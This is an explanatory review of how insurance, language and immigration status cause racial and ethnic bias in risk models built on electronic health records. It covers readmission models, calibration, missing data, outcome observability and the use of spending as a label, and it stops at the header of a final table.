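# Racial and ethnic bias in risk models built on electronic health records, and the role of insurance, language and immigration status

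## Background: risk models, health records and what counts as a confounder

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years or a return to hospital within a month. Hospitals and insurers use these models to decide who gets a follow-up call, a specialist's attention or a place in a care programme. Most of the data come from electronic health records, which reflect how patients reached the health system as well as how ill they were. In the United States, access to care depends heavily on insurance, on sharing a language with the doctor and, for immigrants, on legal status. These factors differ between racial and ethnic groups, so a model can be less accurate for one group than for another even if race is not an input.

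### What a health record holds, and why

An electronic health record is the running file that a hospital or practice keeps on each patient. Perets, Stagno and colleagues, in *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, list its usual contents: demographics, progress notes, current problems, medications, vital signs, past medical history, immunisations, laboratory data and radiology reports. Some data, such as billing codes and many laboratory results, are stored in fixed fields that a program can use directly. Much of the rest is free text.

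Electronic health records are kept mainly for clinical care and billing, and more recently for quality improvement, according to *Mining Electronic Health Records in the Genomics Era*. They were not designed for prediction. Billing strongly affects what they contain, because in the US a diagnosis code is also part of a request for payment. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* explains that doctors therefore have a financial reason to document everything, but risk a fraud charge if they document too much. *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?* mentions that doctors in British general practice also document to meet performance targets that affect their pay.

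A 2009 law helps explain why so much of this data exists. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act provided federal money for the switch from paper, and most US health systems have since adopted electronic records, as Tan, Hatef and colleagues (2020) note in *Including Social and Behavioral Determinants in Predictive Models*.

*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* stresses that health records document what happened and when, but not explicitly why. A missing blood test looks the same in the data whether the doctor saw no need for it, the patient could not pay, or another hospital had already done it.

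### How a model learns from the record

Thirty-day readmission is a convenient example because the outcome is simple and hospitals have money at stake. The US government has penalised hospitals with excessive readmission rates since 2012 (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*).

Alkayali, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility*, built a model of this kind from 617,841 discharges at the Mayo Clinic's 19 hospitals. Each discharge is one row in a table. The row contains the inputs, which are items on file when the patient leaves. The 277 candidate inputs included demographics, earlier hospital use, other illnesses, laboratory values and medications. The row also contains the label, which is the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. In this model,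 the label is whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days, which happened after 16.3% of discharges.

Training is a search for the rule that best reproduces the labels from the inputs. In many older readmission scores the rule is a logistic regression, a weighted sum of the inputs converted into a probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the patient's risk, each x is an input, and the program chooses the weights b to fit the recorded outcomes. LACE, one of the most studied scores of this type, has only four inputs, according to *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022). The Mayo team instead used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that builds a long series of small trees and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Neither method has access to the patient's true condition, so if the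 label is wrong for some patients, training reproduces the mistake.

To test the model, Alkayali and colleagues split the patients into five groups, trained the model on four and predicted the outcomes of the fifth, then repeated this until they had predicted every group. They kept all of a patient's discharges in the same group. Otherwise the model could have scored well just because the same person's earlier stays were in the training data.

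### Scoring the predictions

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Mayo model reached 0.796 at 30 days, so in about 80 of every 100 such pairs the patient who came back had the higher score. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

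Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. The simplest check compares averages, and the Mayo model did well on it, with a mean prediction of 16.5% against an observed rate of 16.3%. A more detailed check fits a regression of the actual outcomes on the predicted risks, using log-odds, which gives an intercept and a slope. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) illustrate both in *Calibration*, using a model for coronary artery disease that researchers tested on patients in Innsbruck.

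- The calibration intercept, estimated with the slope held at 1, should be 0, and a negative value means that predictions are too high. The Innsbruck value was −1.04, at which a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 26%.
- The calibration slope should be 1, and a lower value means that predictions are too extreme. The Innsbruck value was 0.63. Taken alone, it means that predictions of 10% and 90% correspond to real risks of about 20% and 80%.

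A model can rank patients well by risk and still do harm if it is poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk with almost identical AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other overestimates risk and selects 206.

Once a hospital sets such a threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whose predicted risk reaches it. In an ovarian tumour data set that Van Calster and colleagues use as an example, a threshold of 10% identified 414 of 434 cancers, a sensitivity of 95%, but also flagged 164 benign tumours. That may be acceptable, since a 10% threshold implies tolerating up to nine false alarms for each true case. Readmission programmes usually have less capacity for false alarms. If the Mayo hospitals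 offered extra help to the fifth of discharges with the highest predicted risk, 43.1% of that fifth would be true readmissions, which implies a sensitivity of about 53%.

A model can be accurate overall but inaccurate for a small group. Black patients accounted for 4.0% of the Mayo discharges, and 17.3% of those discharges ended in readmission. If the model had, hypothetically, given these patients an average risk of 12%, the mean prediction for the whole cohort would have fallen by only about 0.2 percentage points, and overall calibration would still have looked excellent. Detecting such errors requires a subgroup audit, which tests accuracy separately by race, language, insurance or another characteristic, including characteristics that the model does not use.

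### Race, language and insurance as recorded fields

Such an audit needs the characteristics on file, and each is recorded in a different way, with its own uncertainties. Race and ethnicity are social categories, and the answer in the record usually comes from the patient. In a large intensive-care database from Boston, relatives sometimes answered instead, and staff filled in the field when neither did, according to *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on sepsis patients. The categories also vary between studies. The sepsis study lists Hispanic alongside White, Black and Asian, whereas *Association of race, ethnicity and insurance status with outcomes* (Rehman, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a study of 290 patients in New York, treats Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so a patient can be both Black and Hispanic.

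Health records hold even less detail about language. Limited English proficiency means a limited ability to speak, read, write or understand English. Twersky, Jefferson and colleagues (2024) report in *The Impact of Limited English Proficiency on Healthcare Access and Outcomes* that records with any information on this often list only a primary language, but someone whose first language is Spanish may speak perfect English. Researchers also use primary language as a stand-in for immigrant status, which medical data seldom contain.

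The US has no single public insurance scheme for all residents. Most people of working age have private insurance, usually through an employer. Medicare is the federal programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Medicaid covers people with low incomes; the states run it, partly with federal money, and its rules vary from state to state. Many immigrants cannot enrol in full Medicaid, whatever their income. Those who meet its other conditions can get emergency Medicaid, which pays for emergency treatment, including childbirth, but generally not for follow-up care. People with none of these are uninsured. Emergency departments must still examine and stabilise them, but may bill them for it.

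A single insurance field can be incomplete because a patient can have two insurers. In the New York cohort, 56 patients had Medicaid as their primary insurance and 52 had it as their secondary insurance. A model that uses only the primary insurance field could miss nearly half of the Medicaid coverage in that hospital system.

The following table shows race alongside language and insurance in two sources. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Pradhan, Haug and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the sepsis study, describes 15,601 adults in intensive care with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wang and colleagues analysed 10.6 million adult hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida, using state discharge databases rather than health records.

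| | Sepsis cohort: White | Sepsis cohort: non-White | Maryland: White | Maryland: Black | Florida: White | Florida: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-proficient | 95.5% | 67.6% | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Medicaid | 5.0% | 14.2% | 13.8% | 30.7% | 9.0% | 25.8% |
| Medicare | 50.1% | 38.0% | 53.5% | 41.9% | 60.1% | 40.7% |
| Private insurance | not separated | not separated | 29.8% | 23.8% | 21.0% | 19.8% |
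| Age in years (median in the sepsis cohort, mean elsewhere) | 68 | 64 | 61.4 | 54.0 | 63.1 | 51.1 |

Medicaid is two to three times as common among non-White or Black patients in all three places. Medicare is more common among White patients, at least partly because they are older. Calculated from the counts behind the sepsis columns, non-White patients make up 18% of the cohort, 38% of those on Medicaid and 61% of those with limited English. Including language therefore gives a model a good deal of information about race, but the two are far from equivalent, since about two in five of the patients with limited English were White. The published counts do not show insurance by language. Nationally, people with limited English are three times as likely to be uninsured as people who speak it well, according to Twersky and colleagues.

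### Two meanings of "confounder"

Because these factors tend to occur together, people often call insurance or language a "confounder" of race in a risk model. Strictly, the term applies to the study of causes. Dyer (2025), in *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research*, defines confounding as a bias that can arise when an exposure and an outcome have common causes. In Dyer's example, a study of older adults, certain electrocardiogram findings were associated with disability but did not cause it. The association disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, income, heart disease, stroke and several other factors that could cause both.

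By that standard, insurance is usually not a confounder of race, because having Medicaid does not cause anyone's race. It is better described as a mediator, a step on the path from the exposure to the outcome. Racial disadvantage in work and income affects what insurance people have, and insurance affects their health. A researcher who wants to measure the whole effect of that disadvantage should not adjust for insurance, because doing so removes part of the effect.

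A purely predictive model doesn't estimate a causal effect, so there is no effect for a confounder to distort. According to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, any variable that improves the forecast is useful in prediction, whatever its causal role. Researchers fairly often confuse prediction with estimating causal effects. *Prediction or causality?*, a review of published studies, found that 5 of 47 prediction studies listed leftover confounding as a limitation. More seriously, in 14 of the 47, researchers interpreted predictors as causes, often by suggesting that changing a predictor would improve the patient's prognosis.

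The term "confounder" is still often used more loosely. An "unmodelled confounder" of a risk model is a factor that is linked to both race or ethnicity and the recorded outcome but is missing from the model. There are many such factors. Tan and colleagues cite a review of 106 studies of models based on health records, of which 36 used any social factor, and 19 of those 36 used only race or ethnicity. The looser term is harmless as long as it is clear that leaving out such a factor can make predictions wrong for some patients or leave an error in the label unnoticed.

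A hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose a group of patients with identical recorded inputs is two thirds White and one third Black. Of those with insurance, 10% return to hospital, compared with 20% of those without, and 10% of the White patients and 40% of the Black patients have no insurance. A model without an insurance field predicts a 12% risk for everyone, which is correct on average. But 11% of the White patients and 14% of the Black patients return, so the model underpredicts risk for Black patients. Adding race would correct both averages, but the model would then predict 14% for every Black patient, when the real risk is 10% for those with insurance and 20% for those without. Adding insurance would correct the predictions for insured and uninsured patients of both races.

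Now suppose that half of the uninsured patients who need to return stay home because of the cost. The recorded readmission rate is then 10% with or without insurance. A model that predicts 10% for everyone fits the label perfectly, and no extra input can improve the fit, but the model understates uninsured patients' need by half.

### Three routes from a social factor to a prediction

Insurance, language and immigration status can each act on a model in three ways, and the right response differs for each.

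The most direct route is through illness. A person who cannot afford insulin is more likely to end up in hospital with a complication, and the record of that complication reflects real illness. In the sepsis cohort, 14.2% of non-White patients received renal replacement therapy (mostly dialysis), compared with 9.0% of White patients. If a model gives higher risks to people with failing kidneys, its predictions will differ by race and may still be accurate. Forcing the predictions to be equal across racial groups would hide illness that needs treatment.

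On the input route, the same illness is recorded differently for different patients. Wang and colleagues used a checklist to assess four common readmission models and found that this could happen in all of them. The models depend on earlier visits, diagnoses, tests and medications, and people with poor access to care have fewer of these on file, or have them scattered across several institutions. For example, a health record contains every drug that a doctor prescribes, whereas insurance claims contain only those that the patient collects, and Black patients in the US fill fewer of their prescriptions than White patients do. A hospital that applies a model built on claims to health records may therefore introduce a racial error without changing the program.

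Missing tests raise the same problem. Modellers commonly assume that a test nobody ordered would have come back normal, which Pradhan and colleagues think is likely to introduce bias. However, their cohort showed little difference by race or language in who had a blood lactate test, so unequal testing should be checked for rather than assumed. The Mayo team left missing values as they were and added a marker for each, so that the model could use the absence of a test as information.

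Bias can enter through the label, the outcome a model is trained to predict. Wang and colleagues stress that readmission measures hospital use, which depends on insurance, willingness to seek care and local resources as well as on need. Patients who relapse but don't return to the hospital are counted as successes. Obermeyer and colleagues studied the best-known case, a model that predicted spending as a proxy for medical need.

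A subgroup audit compares predictions with the label group by group, so it can catch errors from the input route but not errors from the label route, where the label has the same fault as the prediction. In Maryland, Wang and colleagues counted unplanned readmissions after 12.8% of Black patients' discharges and 11.1% of White patients'; in Florida the rates were 17.1% and 13.9%. Worse health among Black patients or weaker outpatient care after discharge could produce that gap. If Black patients were also more likely to stay at home when they needed to return, the gap in need would be wider than the recorded gap. The state databases link a patient's stays across hospitals, so they capture returns to a different hospital in the same state, but they have no record of people who needed to be readmitted and never came.

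## Insurance and access to care: what the record leaves out

Two people can have the same illness for the same two years and have very different amounts of data in their health records. In a hypothetical pair, both patients are 52 and have type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and early kidney damage. One has private insurance and sees a doctor in the local hospital system every three months. The other has no insurance, gets a prescription for cheap diabetes tablets from a free clinic across town, and uses the hospital only once, for an emergency visit with an infected foot.

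| In the hospital's record after two years | Insured patient | Uninsured patient |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 8 | 1 |
| Diagnosis codes | 20 (diabetes and high blood pressure each time, kidney disease at the last four visits) | 1 (skin infection) |
| Prescriptions | 24 (three drugs, renewed quarterly) | 1 (antibiotic) |
| Laboratory results | 14 | 2 |

Real records vary just as widely in length. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (Zheng, Khan and colleagues, 2025) used records from Veterans Affairs, the US health system for military veterans. The 987,693 patients had a median of 83 diagnosis entries over about eight years, but a quarter had 13 or fewer and a quarter had 282 or more. Some of that spread reflects illness, since patients who later developed pancreatic cancer had a median of 207 entries. But a short record can belong to a healthy person or to a sick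 person who rarely came in for care.

One diagnosis also tends to lead to others. In British records, people with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test for kidney damage within six months, according to *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026). The insured patient's kidney disease was found because a doctor was already monitoring the diabetes. Insurance is only part of the explanation, though. The paper also cites estimates that around 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure are undiagnosed, even though seeing a doctor there is free.

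### Why a blank lowers the predicted risk

Most models represent each diagnosis as 1 if its code is on file and 0 if it is not. A patient without a condition therefore looks the same as a patient whose condition nobody recorded, as Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a 0 for diabetes in their records. Of these, 900 don't have diabetes, and 5% of them will be admitted to hospital next year. The other 100 have diabetes that was never recorded, and 15% of them will be admitted. That makes 60 admissions, so the model learns a risk of 6% for everyone with a 0. Now suppose that among patients with a 0 who have poor access to care, 30% rather than 10% have unrecorded diabetes. Their true risk is 8%, but the model still predicts 6%.

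Missing values can also carry accurate information. Intensive-care staff measure the sickest patients most often, so patients with more missing values may do better, according to *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections from catheters. But when an uninsured patient needed a kidney test and wasn't there to have it, a model that treats the missing result as a sign of health misjudges that patient's risk.

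Statisticians have a precise way to draw this distinction. Let R show whether a value is on file, X_obs stand for everything that is recorded and X_mis for the missing value. The value is "missing at random" if

P(R | X_obs, X_mis) = P(R | X_obs)

In words, once the recorded data are taken into account, the blank says nothing more about the value behind it. The term is misleading, because the gaps need not be haphazard. A clinic that tests everyone over 60 and few younger people produces data that are missing at random, provided that age is on file and explains who had the test. A program can then estimate a missing result from similar patients who have one. (If a failed data transfer deletes results regardless of who the patients are, they are "missing completely at random".)

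Estimating a missing test result from similar patients works only if the untested patients would have had similar results. Poor access usually makes this untrue. Of two patients with the same age and recorded history, the one who skipped a blood sugar test because of the cost may also have skipped the diabetes tablets, so the missing result would probably have been worse than the tested patient's. Filling the gap with the tested patient's result then makes the untested patient look too healthy. A good measure of access in the record would remove much of this problem, because the program could then compare people who face the same obstacles.

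Some teams instead add a marker for each missing value, as the Mayo readmission team did. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* cautions that such markers work only while the reasons for the missing values stay the same. A change in Medicaid rules could suddenly alter those reasons. The reasons also differ between hospitals, since what gets recorded depends on test ordering, local practice and financial incentives, according to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024). Many developers don't deal with missing data at all. The trade publication EHRIntelligence mentions a review in which only 54% of studies of prediction algorithms accounted for it.

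### How much is missing for people with poor access

Most research on this question uses race or insurance as a stand-in for access to care. Zink, Luan and Chen measured access directly in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024). They used All of Us, a US research programme that links volunteers' health records to surveys, and divided 134,513 participants by whether they had struggled to afford care or had delayed it in the past year. Overall, 42.9% reported trouble affording care and 34.6% reported delaying it. Black and Hispanic participants were more likely than White participants to report such problems.

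Zink and colleagues checked whether 37 conditions that participants reported were also in their health records. For 29 of the 37, the diagnosis was missing significantly more often among people with poor access to care. Among participants who reported high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those with poor access and 41% of those with standard care. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%. These differences between the groups are smaller than the share missing in either group. Some of the missing diagnoses are probably in the records of hospitals outside the programme, and some participants may have been wrong about their conditions.

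The records of people with poor access to care were missing an average of 2.0 diagnoses, compared with 1.7 for others. But people with poor access also reported more illness, so more diagnoses could be missing. In a regression that accounted for which conditions people had, poor access lowered the chance that a reported condition was in their record by only about one percentage point. The effect doubled when the researchers used only the past year of records, as many models do.

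Zink and colleagues trained a model on 52,046 participants without a diabetes code to predict who would get one within two years. Its AUROC was 0.754 overall and did not differ significantly by access to care. At the chosen threshold, however, it identified 66.4% of new cases among people with standard care, 58.2% among those who struggled to afford care and 57.0% among those who had delayed it. When the researchers added self-reported conditions, the rate among those who struggled to afford care rose to 69.4%, which suggests that missing inputs caused much of the gap.

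Only 0.6% of the participants, roughly 310 people across all groups, were newly diagnosed with diabetes, so the published margins of error of less than one percentage point look far too narrow. The study also counted only recorded diagnoses, and people who delay care are less likely to be diagnosed even if they have the disease.

### Care that another hospital recorded

Patients with insurance can have incomplete records too, because they use several hospitals that don't share files. Researchers can measure this with insurance claims, since the insurer gets a bill from whichever hospital provided the care. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, did so for patients in a research network based in Florida. Their measure is the average of two proportions:

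½ × (outpatient visits in health records ÷ outpatient visits in claims + hospital stays in health records ÷ hospital stays in claims)

A patient's data counted as having high continuity if the result was at least 20%. This is a low threshold, but only 24.8% of 24,043 patients with type 2 diabetes reached it. The table gives the share who did, calculated from the published counts.

| | All | Medicaid | Medicare |
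|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.5% | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| Black | 34.5% | 42.0% | 15.5% |
| Hispanic | 39.1% | 49.6% | 13.3% |

Black and Hispanic patients had more complete records than White patients, the opposite of what one might expect. Insurance explains part of the difference. More than 70% of the Black and Hispanic patients were in the Medicaid group, compared with 38% of the White patients, and within Medicare the racial gaps were small. But Medicaid patients do not have more complete records everywhere. In linked data from Massachusetts, health records captured an average of 30% of encounters for Medicare patients and 18% for Medicaid patients.

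Everyone in the Florida cohort had Medicaid or Medicare claims, so the method misses people who were uninsured throughout. Claims also don't record skipped visits. Someone who puts off care for a year and then goes once to a clinic in the network can get a very high continuity score. A high score therefore shows that a patient's care was not scattered, but it is little evidence that the patient received enough care.

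Researchers often handle patchy records by keeping only patients with fuller ones. Sulieman (2025) tested a "loyalty score" for this purpose on All of Us data. The score uses routine items such as vaccinations, blood sugar tests, prescriptions and general check-ups to estimate how much a patient relies on one health system. Someone who never has a check-up because of the cost would tend to score low, even if their record contains all the care they ever received. Huang and colleagues warn that such filters can exclude disadvantaged patients whose data are complete. They also found that models trained on high-continuity patients fitted low-continuity patients worse. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) describes the more general problem that choosing patients by which inputs are available can select a different population from the one the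 model is meant to serve.

### Observability

The same fragmentation affects the outcome. If a patient leaves one hospital and is readmitted to another, the first hospital's record shows no readmission. Yan (2025), in *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, a dissertation that includes a 2022 paper with Pencina, Boulware and Goldstein, calls the captured share "observability". If Y is the true outcome and S the recorded one, it is

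π = P(S = 1 | Y = 1)

A 0 in the record can mean that the patient stayed well or went elsewhere for care. Unlike an ordinary missing value, it leaves no blank to show that data may be missing.

The 2022 paper simulated what happens when records capture events more completely for one group than for another. In one simulation, both groups had a true risk of about 50%, but the record captured every event in one group and only 27% of events in the other, so the second group's recorded rate was about 13%. A model without group as an input underpredicted risk equally for both groups. Adding group made the predictions almost perfect for the fully recorded group but left those for the other group far below its true risk.

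Measured against recorded outcomes, the difference in calibration between the groups fell from 37 percentage points to almost zero once the model included the group variable. An audit that uses recorded outcomes can therefore make the model with the greater racial or social bias look fairer. When a characteristic affects both a patient's true risk and the chance that the outcome is recorded, the result depends on the size and direction of each effect, and the hospital can't separate them using only its own data.

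Yan then estimated observability for a real hospital system, Duke in North Carolina, using 5,564 hospital stays by Medicare patients with kidney failure. For comparison, Yan took 53,009 similar stays from statewide Medicare claims, which should include readmissions to any hospital, and weighted them so that the patients resembled Duke's in age, sex, race, length of stay and diagnoses. The 30-day readmission rate was 27.4% in the weighted claims and 25.1% in Duke's records. Dividing Duke's rate by the claims rate gives an observability of 91.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86.6% to 98.0%.

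The estimates were 92.6% for Black patients, 79.9% for White patients and 57.2% for Hispanic patients. As in Florida, Black patients' data were more complete than White patients'. The figure for Hispanic patients is concerning, but it rests on 93 stays, about 14 of which led to a recorded readmission, and its confidence interval runs from 31% to 84%. It was significantly lower than the figure for Black patients, but not significantly lower than the figure for White patients.

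The method assumes that, after weighting, Duke's patients would have returned to hospital as often as similar patients elsewhere. If Duke prevented more readmissions than other hospitals, the calculation would count those prevented readmissions as missing data. Because every patient had Medicare, the study can't show how much worse observability is for people without insurance.

### Adding and removing data

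The studies discussed so far compare patients who differ in many ways besides the completeness of their records. Teeple and colleagues instead changed the data for the same patients. They used a version of TriageGO, a program that helps emergency staff decide who needs care first. It predicts hospital admission, emergency procedures and critical outcomes (death in hospital or direct admission to intensive care). Its inputs, which exclude race, are age, sex, vital signs, the main complaint, how the patient arrived and the "problem list", where clinicians record a patient's conditions.

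The data came from 61,782 visits by Black and non-Hispanic White adults to the Johns Hopkins emergency department in 2016 and 2017. The researchers trained the models on problem lists as they stood at triage, then tested them on one set of visits twice, once with the triage list and once with the fuller list from the end of the visit or hospital stay. They repeated the training and testing on 50 random resamples of the data. The results for predicting admission were as follows.

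| | Black: list at triage | Black: fuller list | White: list at triage | White: fuller list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.773 | 0.830 | 0.741 | 0.799 |
| Admissions missed | 41.7% | 27.3% | 38.5% | 22.6% |
| False alarms among patients not admitted | 19.9% | 22.6% | 26.4% | 31.6% |

Fuller problem lists improved AUROC and reduced missed admissions, and neither effect differed significantly by race, although false alarms rose more for White patients. Teeple and colleagues conclude that gaps in the problem list are unlikely to cause large racial disparities in this model.

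That conclusion covers only the gaps that staff later filled. At triage, the list was empty in about 36% of visits for both groups. By the end of the visit, it was still empty in 24.1% of Black patients' visits and 20.4% of White patients' visits. Black patients more often left before anyone saw them or went home from the emergency department, so staff had less opportunity to add to the list. The thinnest records may therefore have changed least in the experiment.

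The experiment may also exaggerate the benefit of complete data. Admitted patients stay longer, which gives staff more time to add diagnoses, so the fuller list partly reveals the outcome the model is supposed to predict. The researchers reran the analysis without updating sepsis and acute kidney injury, two conditions that can start in hospital, and got similar results. But the rerun doesn't account for conditions that patients already had and that staff recorded during the longer stay.

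In a 2023 study, *Mining for Equitable Health*, Emily Getzen, Qi Long and colleagues deleted data from real records to imitate different levels of access to care. They removed related items together, such as a diabetes diagnosis and the insulin prescription. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Getzen and Long said that the missing data harmed predictions of diabetes and high blood pressure more for Black patients than for White patients. This is compatible with the Johns Hopkins result, because the deletions show what severe gaps would do if they followed the assumed pattern, whereas the Johns Hopkins team restored information that one hospital happened to collect later.

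Technical fixes for missing data have had mixed results. Teeple's dissertation, *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance*, compared several ways of handling missing data in a model for palliative care. None removed the existing racial disparities. Adding markers for missing values produced the largest disparities, which would have directed more palliative care to White patients. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) combined several test results into a summary score of the body's wear from chronic stress, and found that the method for handling missing results had little effect on predictions from that score. The researchers expected that the method might matter more if each test entered the model separately.

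### What the insurance field can stand for

Even if poor access causes many of the gaps, the insurance field may not reliably detect them, because hospitals keep it for billing. It normally names the payer for one visit. Whatever health insurance the patient has, the payer may be a car insurer after a road accident or the employer's compensation scheme after an injury at work.

Coverage also changes over time. People lose private insurance when they lose a job, drop out of Medicaid when they miss a renewal, and join Medicare at 65. A model that uses two years of records may therefore link a patient's current insurer to visits the patient made, or avoided, under a different one.

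The insurance field sometimes changes after the visit. Hospitals often help uninsured patients apply for Medicaid, which can pay for care they received before applying. The final record then lists "Medicaid" for someone who arrived with no insurance and may have avoided doctors for years because of it. Hospitals have more reason to pursue an application when the bill is large, so the corrected field can also partly reflect how ill the patient turned out to be. A model trained on corrected entries would learn from that information, but it would not be available when the model makes a prediction for a new patient.

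Medicare coverage mostly reflects age, so it adds little information about older people in a model that already uses age. Below 65, it is much more informative because it usually indicates disability or kidney failure. It still misses some disabled people, because most who qualify through disability have to wait two years for coverage to begin.

Medicaid is a reasonable but rough sign of low income. Its income limits are often more generous for pregnant women and children than for other adults, so two people with the same income can have different insurance entries in their records. Among older patients, having both Medicare and Medicaid is a better sign of poverty than having Medicare alone, but a model can detect this only if it uses both the primary and secondary insurance fields. "Uninsured" covers poor people who don't qualify for Medicaid, immigrants whose status excludes them, and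 better-off people between jobs.

The insurance field is weakest as a measure of access. Patients with private insurance may have to pay a deductible before the insurer contributes, and a large one can keep them from seeking care. Health records and claims don't measure access directly, so Zink and colleagues had to rely on a survey. Participants who reported delaying care gave reasons such as out-of-pocket costs, nervousness and being unable to take time off work, none of which appear in an insurance field.

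## Labels made from spending, diagnoses and tests

Gaps in care affect a model's labels as well as its inputs. Developers rarely have a direct measure of illness, so they train models to predict a bill, a diagnosis code, a positive test or a recorded cause of death. Each of these depends both on how ill the person was and on what doctors and officials did.

### The detection formula

If nobody receives a diagnosis by mistake, then

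chance of a recorded illness = chance of illness × chance that the illness is detected

The Duke readmission study's idea of observability also applies to illnesses that go unrecorded because nobody ordered a test or recognised the symptoms.

Suppose that 20% of group A have an illness and doctors detect 90% of cases, while 30% of group B have it and doctors detect 60%. The recorded rate is 18% in both groups. A model that predicts 18% for everyone is perfectly calibrated against the record, but the true risk is a ninth higher than predicted in group A and two thirds higher in group B. A subgroup audit would not reveal this gap, because it compares the predictions with the same record.

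Recording an illness usually takes several steps. The patient has to reach a doctor, the doctor has to order the right test, the test has to detect the illness, and someone has to enter the diagnosis. Losses at each step multiply, so if each of the four is 5% less likely to succeed for one group, that group's recorded illness is 19% lower.

Poor detection does less harm when it affects every group equally. If doctors miss 40% of cases in every group, all the predictions are too low by the same proportion, but the patients are still in the right order, so a programme that takes the 3% with the highest scores would choose the same people as it would if doctors missed no cases.

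### Spending as a label for need

The best-known example of a faulty label comes from a commercial model that many US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the model's scores, inputs and label from a large academic hospital. Outside researchers can rarely get all three. The paper does not name the manufacturer, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified it as Optum.

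The extra help was a high-risk care management programme, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are limited because such programmes are expensive. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their data to their primary care doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

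The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. This choice was conventional. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used models, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They linked each score to the patient's health record and counted the chronic conditions that were active in the predicted year. If R is the score and H is health, a score that reflects need equally well for both groups should satisfy

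E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

Black patients were more ill on average than White patients with the same score, although the two groups should have been equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at equal scores, as measured by laboratory results and vital signs. Based on earlier research on diabetes, the difference in long-term blood sugar implies a 30% difference in death rates.

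The researchers then made the same comparison using spending instead of health, and the disparity almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The model predicted spending accurately for both groups. The disparity in health came from using spending as the label, because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

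Average spending was higher for Black patients than for White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because Black patients were sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20. Spending per condition was lower for Black patients, at roughly $4,400 against $6,300, but a simple comparison of average spending would not have shown this gap.

Everyone in the study had commercial insurance or Medicare, so a lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty keeps even insured people from care, through transport problems, inflexible jobs or a lack of childcare. They also suggest that Black patients' relationships with doctors may contribute, and cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care. Both explanations fit the spending data, in which Black patients had lower costs for specialists and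 planned surgery in hospital, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

### How much a better label would change

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

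People often misread these figures as the share of Black patients who would get help. Only about 3% of all patients are above the threshold. By a rough calculation from the study's counts, the hospital would automatically identify about 12% of Black patients under the simulation, up from about 4.5%.

Even when read correctly, the simulation's result probably overstates what a real model could achieve. The simulation used each patient's actual illness in the predicted year, which nobody knows in advance. It also replaced White patients only with Black patients, although some White patients below the threshold were presumably sicker than some patients above it.

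In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers used the hospital's data, again without race, to train three new models that differed only in their label. The table shows the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Label | Black share of this group | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
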